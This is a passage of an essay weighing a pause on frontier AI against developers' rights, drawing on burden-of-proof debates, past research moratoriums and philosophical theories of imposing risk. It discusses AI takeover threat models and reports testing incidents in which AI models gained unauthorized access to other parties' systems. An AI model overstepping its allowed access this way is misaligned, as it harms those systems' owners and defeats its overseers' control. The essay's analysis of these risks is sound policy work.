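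The reason, he argues, is that nobody can work out most of the interesting facts about the world by thinking alone. If a dry planet were about to get rain, no amount of intelligence could predict exactly where its rivers and lakes would lie in 50 years, because no calculation could reach the answer faster than the physical process itself. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. Living cells and economies pose the same difficulty, so even a superintelligent system would have to run experiments, which take time and money. Much practical knowledge is also hidden inside organizations such as the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, where no single employee has all of it. Ball thinks taking over the world would require too many steps that depend on such experiments and knowledge, so he considers extinction highly unlikely and opposes pauses and bans.

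Ball says he would support banning AI development if he shared some campaigners' fear that a system could go overnight from today's knowledge to fully working machines the size of molecules.

One reader replied under the essay that an AI could take over without anything close to perfect prediction. People run the economy and build extremely complicated chip-making machines without predicting the course of every river. A system that could do all the useful work people do, with billions of robots to do it, would already have enough power. Another reader thought a system would only need to manipulate people and seize power as human dictators do, but much more effectively. A third critic imagined 10,000 copies of a system, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, which together would do about 274 years of thinking in one day.

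Those 274 years would contain only one day's worth of experiments, so the third critic does not answer Ball's main point. The first reader does answer it. Ball gives good reasons to doubt a sudden takeover by a newly switched-on machine. They are weaker reasons to doubt a slower takeover, in which companies and governments give AI systems more and more of the work because the systems do it well, and the systems learn what TSMC knows by working there.

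In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, SE Gyges denies that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Gyges sees AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are but perhaps more so, and thinks society should manage its risks in similar ways. This is a good reply to people who think doom is inevitable, but a weaker one to Elmore, whose argument needs only a serious chance of disaster.

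In an opinion piece that Jewish World Review carried in April 2026, the writer argues that campaigners were wrong to call it reckless to go beyond GPT-4, because GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 followed without catastrophe. If each of those three models had carried a 5 percent chance of catastrophe (an invented figure), the chance of getting through all three safely would have been 0.95³, or about 86 percent, so we should expect no catastrophe even at that level of risk. If each had carried a 50 percent chance, the chance of getting through safely would have been about 12 percent. The lack of a catastrophe so far is therefore decent evidence against the view that the next model would probably kill everyone, but weak evidence against lower estimates of the risk.

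Some skeptics do give numbers. Barnett puts the chance that all intelligent life dies out this century at around 1 percent, partly because complex life has survived for hundreds of millions of years. His estimate excludes a future in which AI systems replace every human, because he counts them as possible successors to humanity. Even a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so a low estimate is not enough by itself to permit development.

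Events in 2026 have made it harder to call the danger purely speculative. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other people's systems during testing, and reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. It argues for slowing down because nobody knows how to keep people reliably in control of the most capable systems. The Cato Institute (2026) disagrees, arguing that it would be unfair to hamper a product's development because of its testers' errors. It says that in the cases at Anthropic and Meta, testers had given the models internet access by mistake, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

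The Cato Institute may well be right that these models were not hostile. Still, companies will make more such mistakes, and a model that breaks into a real company when someone misconfigures a test is dangerous whatever the cause. But breaking into computers is far from killing billions of people, and the Institute for Law & AI itself says that today's systems are not yet willing or able to disable the power grid of the whole northeastern United States. The incidents help show that AI could in principle escape its makers' control, but how deadly that would be is still disputed.

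### The threat from a state that can enforce a pause

Belrose's other objection would hold even if the danger were real. She thinks a worldwide pause would need something like a global government to enforce it, and that such a government would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe too. She also fears war. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of a ban, has written that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data center by airstrike.

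Ball argues that governments are not neutral guardians of the public. He wrote his essay soon after drawing what he calls a firm line against actions the US government had taken against the AI industry. He thinks a model's makers must decide what it should value in order to align it. He says the Constitution protects those decisions as speech, and that a state that controlled AI development would make them for everyone. He also worries that, because the government is itself racing for powerful AI, a power to pause would give it more leverage over the companies without making anyone safer. Ball has a professional stake in this debate, since he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would build a policy team at OpenAI.

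Mowshowitz replies by comparing three futures: companies carry on as they are, governments organize a competent pause, or governments intervene and make everything worse. He agrees with Ball that bad intervention would be worse than carrying on. But he thinks carrying on will probably end in disaster, so he would accept some risk of bad intervention for the chance of a good pause. Someone who expects the companies to succeed should choose differently, so the objection from state power is much more persuasive to people who already think the danger is small.

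AI can also concentrate power without a pause. Ball himself told Wiblin that he worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies come to be worth $50 trillion. Restrictions also differ in the powers they give governments. A flat halt to large training runs would require intrusive searches for data centers and inspections of them, but it would not let officials choose which values a model has. An agency that approves some models and rejects others would have more opportunity to favor its friends. People who fear the state should perhaps prefer a flat halt to case-by-case approval, though a halt would also stop more harmless work.

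If Belrose and Ball are right, governments should not have the power to stop developers, but developers may still wrong the public by continuing to build.

### When neither side can prove its case

The burden of proof decides who prevails when neither side can prove its case. For example, under the 1938 drug law, a company submitted its evidence and could sell the drug if officials did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. From 1962, it had to wait for their approval. If the evidence was inconclusive and officials did nothing, the company could sell the drug under the first rule but not under the second.

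Suppose the best available estimate is that an AI model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer may go ahead under a rule that stops work only when someone shows that disaster is more likely than not, but must stop under a rule that allows work only when the developer shows that the risk is below 1 percent. The two rules lead to different decisions for any estimate between 1 and 50 percent, and most of the figures that researchers and executives offer are in that range.

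The choice of rule depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. Let S be the harm from wrongly stopping, G the harm from wrongly going ahead, and p the probability of catastrophe. Going ahead has the lower expected harm only if p is less than S/(S + G). If a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as a needless halt, developers should stop at any risk above 1 percent. Campaigners think G is enormous because nobody can undo extinction. Belrose would say S is enormous too, because a tyranny set up to enforce the halt might also be permanent, and others add the deaths that delay might cause. Elmore thinks this calculation is the wrong way to decide.

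Requiring proof of harm favors developers when evidence is missing, because some harms are hard to prove even when they are real. Brown (2026) describes a similar problem in lawsuits over newly recognized illnesses. Courts want large studies that link a chemical to a disease, but such studies are least likely to exist when few people were exposed, nobody measured the exposure well, or several chemicals were involved. A claimant can therefore lose even though the chemical made her ill. The problem is extreme for human extinction, since there can be no record of past cases. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude from the lack of past data that estimating the probability of extinction is meaningless. The lack of data is a reason to distrust such estimates, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

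Politicians have applied this burden of proof. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and others told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the safety bill, SB 1047, and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Nobody had shown that the models were safe, but his standard did not require developers to do so.

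Each rule can also prevent people from gathering the evidence that would overturn it. If developers may build until someone shows harm, the public discovers the harm by suffering it. But requiring developers to show safety first prevents anyone from studying the stronger models whose safety is in question, which is Belrose's objection to a pause. The split burden avoids some of this problem because critics can show a general danger without waiting for a disaster, and developers can test each system in stages.

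A requirement to prove safety still needs a standard that someone could meet. A participant in a related online discussion pointed out that nobody can currently prove an AI system safe, so a law that literally required proof would ban all AI development. A looser law might only require developers to send a government office a 6,000-page document that had little to do with safety.

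## The objection that a pause without an exit is unfair to developers

A developer might accept that it has to show its systems are safe but still ask what would be enough to show it. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Elmore described people who insist that anyone who wants a pause must tell the companies how they can end it.

Elmore did not name these people, and the critics who have written most carefully about open-ended pauses call them unworkable or harmful rather than unfair. This section therefore reconstructs the argument that such a pause wrongs developers from points that people made for other reasons. The argument combines three complaints: that a rule should make clear how to comply with it, that a standard nobody can meet is in effect a ban, and that a halt burdens careful companies and their investors along with careless ones.

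### A rule should say how to comply

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, criticized campaigners for vagueness in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He reasoned that people who ask for a pause presumably have a condition in mind for ending it, and that those who don't are asking for a stop, which he sympathized with but thought unrealistic. In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company promises to pause its own work under certain conditions. Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, wanted campaigners to get their exit condition written into these policies and then into law. He thought companies and governments could not act on a call to pause with no exit condition.

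That is a complaint about what works in politics. A complaint about fairness would start from how officials treat other businesses. When a health inspector closes a restaurant, the owner gets a list of faults and can ask to reopen once she has fixed them. A developer under an open-ended pause gets no such list. It can obey the pause by stopping training, but it doesn't know how to get the pause lifted.

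Hubinger's own plan leaves part of the list blank. He thought researchers could already reliably measure what a model can do, such as copy itself to other computers, but not whether it would ever try. His ideal policy would therefore state openly that nobody yet knows what would show that a model capable of seizing power is safe, and would leave that part for later research to fill in. If the research failed, companies would stay blocked. That could also happen under Elmore's pause, but Hubinger's would begin later, when tests found dangerous abilities.

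One commenter on Hubinger's post wanted concrete criteria for ending a pause, but thought it dangerous to expect them before anyone was ready to give them. Researchers under pressure to produce a measurement may measure what is easy instead of what matters. A bad exit test could do more harm than having none, because it would give a dangerous system official approval.

### Why Elmore won't name criteria

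Elmore told the podcast that she would like to know what should end a pause, but that nobody does. She also wanted any policy to allow for the possibility that nobody can make the technology safe. She denied that the public owes the companies criteria for ending a pause, because she thinks the companies owe the public a guarantee.

When the host of The Inside View asked her about a 50-year pause, she said that theoretical research might produce results in that time. If it didn't, people might conclude that they could never be sure of safety in advance, and decide not to build such systems at all. She had told Scott Alexander to list her among the supporters of a total stop, given how he had divided the positions, though she prefers the word "pause". But she doesn't expect the research to fail. She told the Future of Life Institute that if the pause starts early enough, a likely outcome is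 that researchers find a safe way to build AI and people get many of its benefits.

Elmore does have an exit condition, that the systems are safe, but she has no test for it. Her point about ignorance is a good reason not to invent a test, but it does not show that companies have no right to one, since people can owe things they are unable to provide. For that claim, she relies on her view of who is endangering whom. If a man keeps explosives in his cellar, his neighbors may tell him to stop without first designing a safe storeroom for him. If he wants to go on keeping them, it is his job to work out how to do so safely.

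Unlike the neighbors, a government that orders him to clear the cellar is using force, so he can reasonably ask whom to see when he thinks he has built a safe storeroom. Elmore, a campaigner, told the podcast that one advantage of advocacy is being able to say what outcome you want and leave the exact policy to others. That is reasonable for a campaigner, but someone eventually has to write the law.

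Stated exit terms would also protect the public. Without them, a later government could end the pause because of an economic slump or a lobbying campaign and break no commitment. Elmore considers companies' responsible scaling policies better than nothing because they give some indication of what would make a company stop. A law could likewise indicate what would let training resume, and critics could hold the government to it.

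### The exit that PauseAI does name

In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the global group PauseAI proposes that development resume "when building provably safe AI becomes possible". It also wants a broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. PauseAI says clearly when work should resume because it takes seriously a worry of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He fears that concern about AI might one day go so far that all AI development becomes taboo or illegal, and people never get its benefits.

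PauseAI and Elmore do not quite contradict each other, because a campaign can think it wise to name a condition without thinking it owes companies one. But they would hold a developer to different standards. For example, nobody has proved that airliners are safe the way a mathematician proves a theorem, but experts broadly agree that they are, and passengers have what most people would call a reasonable guarantee. A developer with equally good evidence that an AI system is safe might satisfy Elmore and the experts but would fail a strict requirement of proof.

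Some of the conditions are also outside any developer's control. In her Future of Life Institute profile, *Holly Elmore*, Elmore writes that PauseAI US wants the pause to last until there is representative oversight as well as a safe way to continue. No company can create representative oversight on its own, however good its research. This is less unfair than it sounds, because an airline with perfect aircraft also cannot serve a city until someone builds a runway and staffs a control tower, and it cannot reasonably say that the city has wronged it.

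A draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have an international agency decide when a pause ends. Under Article IV, a country that discovers a training run above the treaty's limits must halt it, and the run may resume only if the agency approves, so the developer would at least know whom it had to persuade. The agency could also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, until it considered them safe.

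### How a temporary halt can become permanent

Barnett doubts that anyone could meet a requirement to prove safety. Many people worry most about a system that hides its intentions even under close examination. Ruling that out would take what he calls an incredible breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In 2023 he did not expect anyone to meet the standard within six months, and he doubted that anyone would meet it within decades or even centuries.

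Barnett thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through legal restrictions with no predictable end. Legislatures could impose a ban openly, as many have done with human cloning, or rules could be so strict that they amount to one. Barnett's example of the second route is nuclear power in the United States, where building a plant is legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990, in part because regulators could keep tightening the rules. Hubinger considers how to bring about a full stop, and thinks the best way would be a scaling policy with thresholds that are "essentially impossible to meet".

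Barnett's remaining route to a pause without an exit is a halt that starts out temporary. People who want it to continue for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, might take control of it. Compute overhang could also prolong it. A government that fears a sudden jump in capabilities when the halt ends may keep extending it, which makes the eventual jump larger.

His main example is Germany. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered the country's oldest reactors to close for three months while experts reviewed their safety. None of those reactors reopened. That summer parliament voted by a large majority to give up nuclear power altogether, and the last three plants closed in April 2023.

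Neither the fixed end date nor the review prevented the reactors from closing permanently. A commission of engineers found that German plants were in some respects sturdier than the ones at Fukushima, but the government had never committed itself to reopening plants that passed. A separate commission on ethics recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. But the case is more complicated than Barnett suggests, because Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident. So the country returned to an earlier plan that had wide support. This is better evidence that opponents of a technology can use a halt to win an old argument than that temporary halts tend to become permanent.

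Barnett also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which he says later became law in the 1963 treaty. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed, so the treaty came after the moratorium had collapsed.

Even if Barnett is right about how long a pause might last, a campaigner can reply that its length does not matter if the systems remain dangerous. One reader told him that a decades-long pause would be worthwhile for even a 20 percent chance of becoming 80 percent sure that AI was safe. Barnett's argument is stronger against a pause that outlasts the danger. If a government halted AI to protect people's lives, and researchers then solved the safety problem, keeping the halt to protect jobs would need a justification other than the right not to be killed.

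### Careful companies and their investors

PauseAI considers the objection that its proposed pause might let less careful companies catch up with OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, whose founders all worried about the risks of AI. It answers that this would be a fair concern if the pause ended on a fixed date. Under its proposal, the pause would last until people could prove that AI can be built safely, so companies that caught up still could not build unsafe systems. This answer is good as long as the test for ending the pause works and every company has to pass it.

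Whether a pause is fair to careful companies is a separate question from which companies will lead when it ends. When regulators find a flaw in a type of aircraft, they ground every plane of that type, including those of airlines with spotless records, because an airline's care cannot remove the flaw. Similarly, if nobody knows how to control a very capable AI system, a careful company's model is dangerous too. But if a company's care does make its models safer, it has a reasonable complaint about a halt that gives it no chance to show this.

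A pause that binds only careful developers would be harder to defend. A commenter on Hubinger's post points out that Anthropic changed its scaling policy. In the first version, Anthropic held that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. In the second, it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same danger threshold. The company did not want to bear the burden alone, and a pause by treaty would spread that burden among developers.

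Investors would lose money in any pause, including those who backed the most careful company. Elmore acknowledged on the podcast that Anthropic's investors would not like it if the company scrapped its current approach to safety and started over. She considers this a reason to be suspicious when companies insist that safety research requires more powerful models.

The German case helps to distinguish the losses investors must accept from those they can complain about. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the nuclear phase-out but required compensation for certain losses, including money companies had spent in reliance on the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the operators about 2.4 billion euros. The companies' strongest claim was based on a specific promise that the state had made and then withdrawn. An AI investor whose government had promised that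 a particular project could go ahead might have a similar claim, but an investor who had only hoped that nobody would regulate AI would not. Even a good claim to compensation would not give an investor the right to continue the project.

### Two research pauses that ended

Barnett counts two halts in biological research among the moratoriums that ended quickly. Both began before anyone had written the rules for resuming work, so they are a good test of whether a pause needs exit criteria from the start.

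In July 1974 a committee of 11 American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting animal virus genes into them. Several signatories did recombinant DNA research themselves. The halt was voluntary and was to last until people had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading.

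That was a vague exit condition, but the letter was more specific about the procedure. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the hazard, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. These still forbade some experiments, but officials relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

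Researchers had largely written the conditions for lifting the moratorium on their own work, and not everyone trusted them. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. The council then extended it, as Barnett would predict. But it had appointed a panel of residents to hear from both sides. In early 1977 the panel recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

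The other halt concerned gain-of-function research, which here meant experiments that could make viruses deadlier or help them spread. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such work on the viruses that cause influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. It said the halt would last until it adopted a new policy, after advice from a federal biosecurity board and discussion at the National Academies. Funding agencies could grant exceptions for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. Scientists therefore knew from the start who would advise on the new rules and how to ask for an exception, but not what the rules would require.

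The biosecurity board made its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department published the final framework that December, when the funding halt ended after 38 months. That is slow for a moratorium on Barnett's list of the ones that ended quickly. (The government ordered another halt to funding for dangerous research of this kind in May 2025, so getting out of a pause once does not guarantee staying out.)

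The authorities did not demand proof of safety in either case. The DNA guidelines called for containment in proportion to the hazard, and the criteria in the virus framework included whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Competent laboratories could meet these standards, partly because biologists already knew how to contain microbes. Whether AI developers could do anything similar depends on what they would have to show. The halts were also much narrower than a general pause on frontier AI, and the scientists had other research they could do. But both cases count against the claim that nobody can fairly start a pause without knowing exactly what will end it.

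### What the government would owe developers

A weaker form of the complaint that a rule should say how to comply still holds. If the danger to the public is what justifies a pause, the justification ends when developers have addressed the danger, and a government that refuses to look at their evidence cannot know whether they have. A government that imposes a pause therefore owes developers a body to apply to, a chance to present their case, reasons if it turns them down, and a date for looking again. Elmore's point that nobody knows the criteria for ending a pause does not excuse a government from providing these. The Asilomar meeting and the federal biosecurity board also began work without known criteria. But the duty falls on whoever imposes the pause, so Elmore is right that campaigners do not have to supply the criteria.

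Developers have a much weaker claim to a standard that they can meet. Suppose doctors quarantine a traveler who may have caught a deadly new disease, although they have no test for it and cannot promise to find one. She is blameless and has always been careful. She can demand that they keep looking for a test, review her case regularly and release her once the danger has passed, but she can't demand a test that she is sure to pass. A company whose training runs might kill people can't demand a standard it is sure to meet either, and it has less to complain about than she does, because losing business is less serious than losing one's freedom.

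A developer could fairly object to a safety test that even a perfectly safe system would fail. Such a test wouldn't measure danger, and the government would be banning AI while claiming to regulate it. The objection doesn't apply when every system fails because every system is still dangerous. A literal demand for proof could turn out to be a test that safe systems also fail, which is why Elmore's "reasonable guarantee" is easier to defend than PauseAI's "provably safe".

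German courts heard a similar dispute over the three-month closure of 2011. The energy company RWE sued over its two reactors at Biblis, and in 2013 a court in the state of Hesse ruled the closure order unlawful, partly because officials had not given the company a hearing first. By then parliament had passed the law ending nuclear power, and the reactors stayed shut.

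## When exposing people to a risk of death violates their rights

A man breaks into a sleeping stranger's house, puts one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, holds the gun to her head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. She never finds out, and he never does anything like it again. Most people would say he wronged her, although he didn't kill, hurt or frighten her.

A woman drives to the shops. She is sober and keeps to the speed limit, but there is a small chance that a tire will burst and she will kill someone on the sidewalk. The people she passes have not agreed to this risk, yet hardly anyone thinks she wrongs them.

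The roulette and the drive both expose strangers to a chance of death, and neither kills anyone. If developing frontier AI is like the roulette, developers infringe the public's right even if nothing ever goes wrong, but if it is like the drive, they may be doing nothing wrong even though a disaster is possible. Philosophers explain the difference between the two cases in several ways, which lead to different conclusions about AI. The works they come from are not about AI, so the conclusions about it below are reconstructions.

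### Why a right against all risk forbids too much

The simplest explanation of why the roulette is wrong is that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. David McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, calls this claim the Risk Thesis. But almost everything people do carries some risk to others. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the example of making toast, which exposes a neighbor to perhaps a one-in-billions chance of dying in a fire. If the right had no exceptions, it would forbid almost everything people do. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) calls this the Paralysis Problem.

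An obvious repair is to limit the right to high risks. If the estimates that campaigners quote are correct, AI developers would clearly infringe that right. The chance of death in the roulette case is about 17 percent. A radio host attributed an estimate of 25 percent to Dario Amodei, and the researchers' median answer was 5 percent, which is like roulette with a 20-chambered gun. Any sensible threshold would count both as high risks. But if the true chance were one in a billion, developers would not infringe anyone's right.

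It is hard to say where the threshold should be, and *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that the paralysis problem looks fatal for a right against risk unless someone can say where it lies. A threshold also gives odd results. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger seems wrong even if the gun has a million chambers, although the chance of death is no higher than the one an ordinary driver imposes on someone who lives by the road.

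A threshold also allows small risks that add up, like those from successive generations of models. When different companies impose these risks, each company can stay below the threshold even if the combined risk is far above it. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick noticed this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought there was a case for prohibiting such a set of acts as a whole, but that banning every one of them would be needlessly strict. Choosing which acts may continue requires a central body with the authority to decide, and individuals who merely respect one another's rights don't have one.

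### Forbidding a risk or charging for it

Nozick argues that only a minimal state that protects people's rights is legitimate, but he also thinks people may stop others from doing dangerous things. This makes him hard to cite in support of the view that respect for liberty protects AI developers.

He pictures each person's rights as a boundary and asks whether others may cross it if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the person no worse off than if they had not crossed. He thinks they sometimes may not, and one reason is fear. Someone who hears that a neighbor broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the neighbor lucky. But if a man tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid. Everyone else who hears of such a system will be afraid too, and nobody will compensate them for it. Another reason is that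 no payment can make up for some injuries.

Acts that only might harm someone are harder for Nozick. A society could prohibit such an act even when it turns out to hurt nobody, allow it if the person pays those he actually harms, or make him pay everyone he puts at risk. Nozick admits that his tradition has no precise rule for choosing. He considers drawing the line at a certain expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). But a natural-rights theorist holds that stealing even a penny violates a right, so the line would have to be very low. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected cost of one cent, so the rule would again forbid making toast.

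One of his examples is close to AI. A manufacturer wants to use a process that is efficient and very risky, though harmless if things go well. Nozick thinks the people who live near the factory may stop him and owe him nothing for his lost profits. He contrasts this with a society that forbids a person with epilepsy to drive. Almost everyone drives, and someone who can't is at a serious disadvantage, so the people who gain safety from the ban should make it up to him, for example by paying for taxis. Training frontier models is not a normal part of almost everyone's life, and a company that loses its most profitable project still has others. On this view, people who halt frontier AI because it is too dangerous do not have to compensate the companies. (Governments may still owe money for promises that they made and broke, as in the German nuclear case.)

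A developer could reply that Nozick also allows for risks that are worth taking. A society might permit mining and railways because they are valuable enough, he says, even though they endanger a passerby as much as a game of compulsory Russian roulette would. Whether building the AI is permissible would then depend on how large the risk is and how valuable the work is. But a promise to pay for any damage would not be enough to make it permissible, since no payment can compensate the dead. Training the model quietly so that nobody is afraid would not help either. Nozick thinks others may stop a man who punishes people by a very unreliable method, such as reading tea leaves, even if he does it only once in ten years and causes no general alarm.

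### Judging an act by what actually happens

Judith Jarvis Thomson considers a person who turns on her stove and, by a freak accident she could not have foreseen, causes her neighbor's death. In the essay "Imposing Risks", Thomson claims that the person ought not to have caused the death but that turning on the stove was permissible.

Thomson's later book *The Realm of Rights* (1990) is stricter about such cases. She describes a man who comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hall. One evening, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, the switch sends a small flash of lightning through the house next door and badly burns his neighbor. Although the man is not at fault, Thomson holds that he infringed his neighbor's claim not to be harmed and ought not to have flipped the switch. She points out how odd it would be to tell him beforehand that flipping the switch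 will violate a right only if you share what you know about the wiring.

Her test is therefore whether the act will in fact cause harm. If training a certain model will kill people, they already have a claim that the company not train it, even if nobody could know this yet. The company's sincere belief that the model is safe affects how much it is to blame, but not whether it infringes their claim. If the model will harm nobody, training it does not infringe the public's claim not to be harmed.

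Thomson also thinks a person can cause harm through someone else's free choice. In one example, a man asks his neighbor on a very hot day whether it is "hot enough" for him, and the neighbor flies into a rage and shoots the mailman in the foot. Thomson says the first man caused the injury, though he was not at fault. By the same reasoning, if a terrorist learned from a company's model how to make a deadly virus and killed people with it, the company would be among the causes of the deaths. Unlike the man, the company would also be at fault if it could have foreseen the attack.

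This view explains why good intentions do not settle whether a developer has infringed anyone's right, but a government can't use it to decide what to do, because nobody knows in advance which models will kill people. If one killed everyone, nobody would be left to act once the violation was clear. The view also has trouble explaining how the man with the revolver violated the sleeping stranger's rights by risking the stranger's life, since he did the stranger no harm. Thomson can call him reckless and a burglar, but according to McCarthy she argues against a right not to have risks imposed on you, even one limited to high risks.

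A right has to cover risk as well as harm if it is to guide people before they act. Reeves (2015) argues in *Standard Threats* that human rights largely protect people from having risks imposed on their important interests, and that this is why rights can be used to guide policy and hold institutions to account. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal argument from the right to life that states must regulate AI that threatens human existence.

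### A right that benefits can outweigh

McCarthy accepts the Risk Thesis, so on his view the driver does infringe the rights of the people she passes. He avoids paralysis by denying that rights are absolute. An infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person whose right is infringed, and only a small good is needed to outweigh a small burden.

He measures the burden by multiplying the harm by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a one-unit harm that is sure to happen. Everyday driving needs very little to justify it. Speeding needs more, though taking a critically injured person to the hospital may be enough. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is so bad that, outside special cases such as self-defense, no amount of good would justify it without her consent.

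The gun with a million chambers is a problem for this measure. McCarthy imagines that he drives in the country every Sunday for pleasure and exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a one-in-a-million risk of death. If he got the same pleasure from playing roulette on Jones with the million-chambered gun, the burden and benefit would be the same, yet only the roulette seems wrong. He answers that it can matter whether a person intends a bad outcome or only foresees it, so a full theory would take intentions into account. AI development is more like the Sunday drive in this respect, since companies do not aim at anyone's death.

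Another of McCarthy's examples is more useful for AI. Smith wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical, but disposing of it safely is rather expensive. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbor Bloggs will bear a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people will each bear a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. McCarthy thinks that if saving the money does not justify using the pond, it does not justify using the river either, even though each person downstream bears a tenth of Bloggs's risk. He suggests that the best explanation is that the million people's rights combine into a stronger constraint, though he admits that nobody has a complete theory of how rights combine.

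Smith's safe alternative matters in this example. A developer's alternatives might be to wait for better safety research or to build narrower systems. But *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that some of the danger may come from general intelligence itself, so a system could be dangerous even if its makers give it the goals they want. Its argument therefore raises the question of whether anyone should build general AI at all. The argument appeals to precaution rather than rights, but it would matter to McCarthy's test, because if no amount of care could remove the risk, the benefits would have to justify all of it.

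McCarthy's theory also explains why a government may act before a disaster happens. If imposing an unjustified risk on people already infringes their rights, others may use proportionate force to prevent it, and a government may punish it after fair procedures.

### Expected deaths among 8.2 billion people

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If training a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of them, each person's risk is about the same as Jones's on a Sunday, but the expected number of deaths is 8,200.

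| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths | A similar risk to one person |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,200 | Living beside the road on which McCarthy takes one Sunday drive |
| One in ten thousand | 820,000 | Slightly less than an American's chance of dying in a road crash in a year |
| One in ten | 820 million | Being the target of roulette with a ten-chambered gun |

The word "risk" can refer to either of the first two columns. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists among its technical meanings both the probability of an unwanted event and the statistical expectation of such events. A company that says the risk is tiny and a critic who says it is enormous can both be right, if the company means the probability and the critic means the expected deaths.

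On McCarthy's theory, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction burdens each person very little, but the rights of 8.2 billion people combine. If they add up, the company needs 8,200 times as much justification as Smith needs for pouring his chemical into the river. A cure for a common cancer might be enough, but a slightly better chatbot would not be. If the chance of extinction were one in ten thousand, the company would need a hundred times as much justification again. If it were one in ten, McCarthy would probably class each person's burden with those imposed by the high doses of radiation, which no benefit to others can justify.

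The expected number of deaths doesn't fully measure how bad a risk of extinction is. Suppose 8.2 billion people each face a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, as they might from traffic. Almost certainly, between 7,900 and 8,500 of them will die. If they instead share a single one-in-a-million risk of extinction, they will almost certainly all survive. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but only extinction would also prevent every future life and leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

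The number of expected deaths also doesn't show who is risking whose life. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that a theory that tells people to maximize expected benefit doesn't distinguish between exposing yourself to a serious danger and exposing someone else to it for the same purpose. If one test pilot risks her own life and another risks a stranger's, the expected deaths can be the same, but only the stranger can complain that the risk violates their rights.

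### Risks in a system that benefits the people exposed

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but allows that other considerations can override it. He says they do if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed, not just people on average.

Driving passes this test reasonably well. Other drivers endanger you, but you are allowed to endanger them in the same way, and you benefit from ambulances, buses and delivery vans even if you never drive. The man's use of the revolver fails the test because the sleeping stranger gains nothing from any practice that allows him to point a gun at her.

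Nozick discusses a similar proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who suggested that people would willingly trade the right to impose normal risks of death on one another. Nozick objects that a child killed by a car bore the risk without ever having a chance to impose one. The exchange is much more lopsided with AI. A farmer in Chad may bear the same risk of extinction as the head of an AI company, but he can't impose a similar risk on the company, and he may never use its products.

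Since people do not impose this risk on one another, developers can pass Hansson's test only through the benefits of AI. How large these must be depends on the risk and the person. Suppose AI either kills everyone at once or adds x years to the life of a girl who can expect to live another 75. If the chance of extinction is p, her life expectancy rises only if (1 − p)(75 + x) is greater than 75. At a one-in-a-million risk, about 40 extra minutes of life are enough. At one in ten thousand she needs less than three days, but at one in ten she needs more than eight years. An elderly man who expects to live another nine years needs only about one extra year at the one-in-ten risk, so the same gamble may raise his life expectancy and lower hers.

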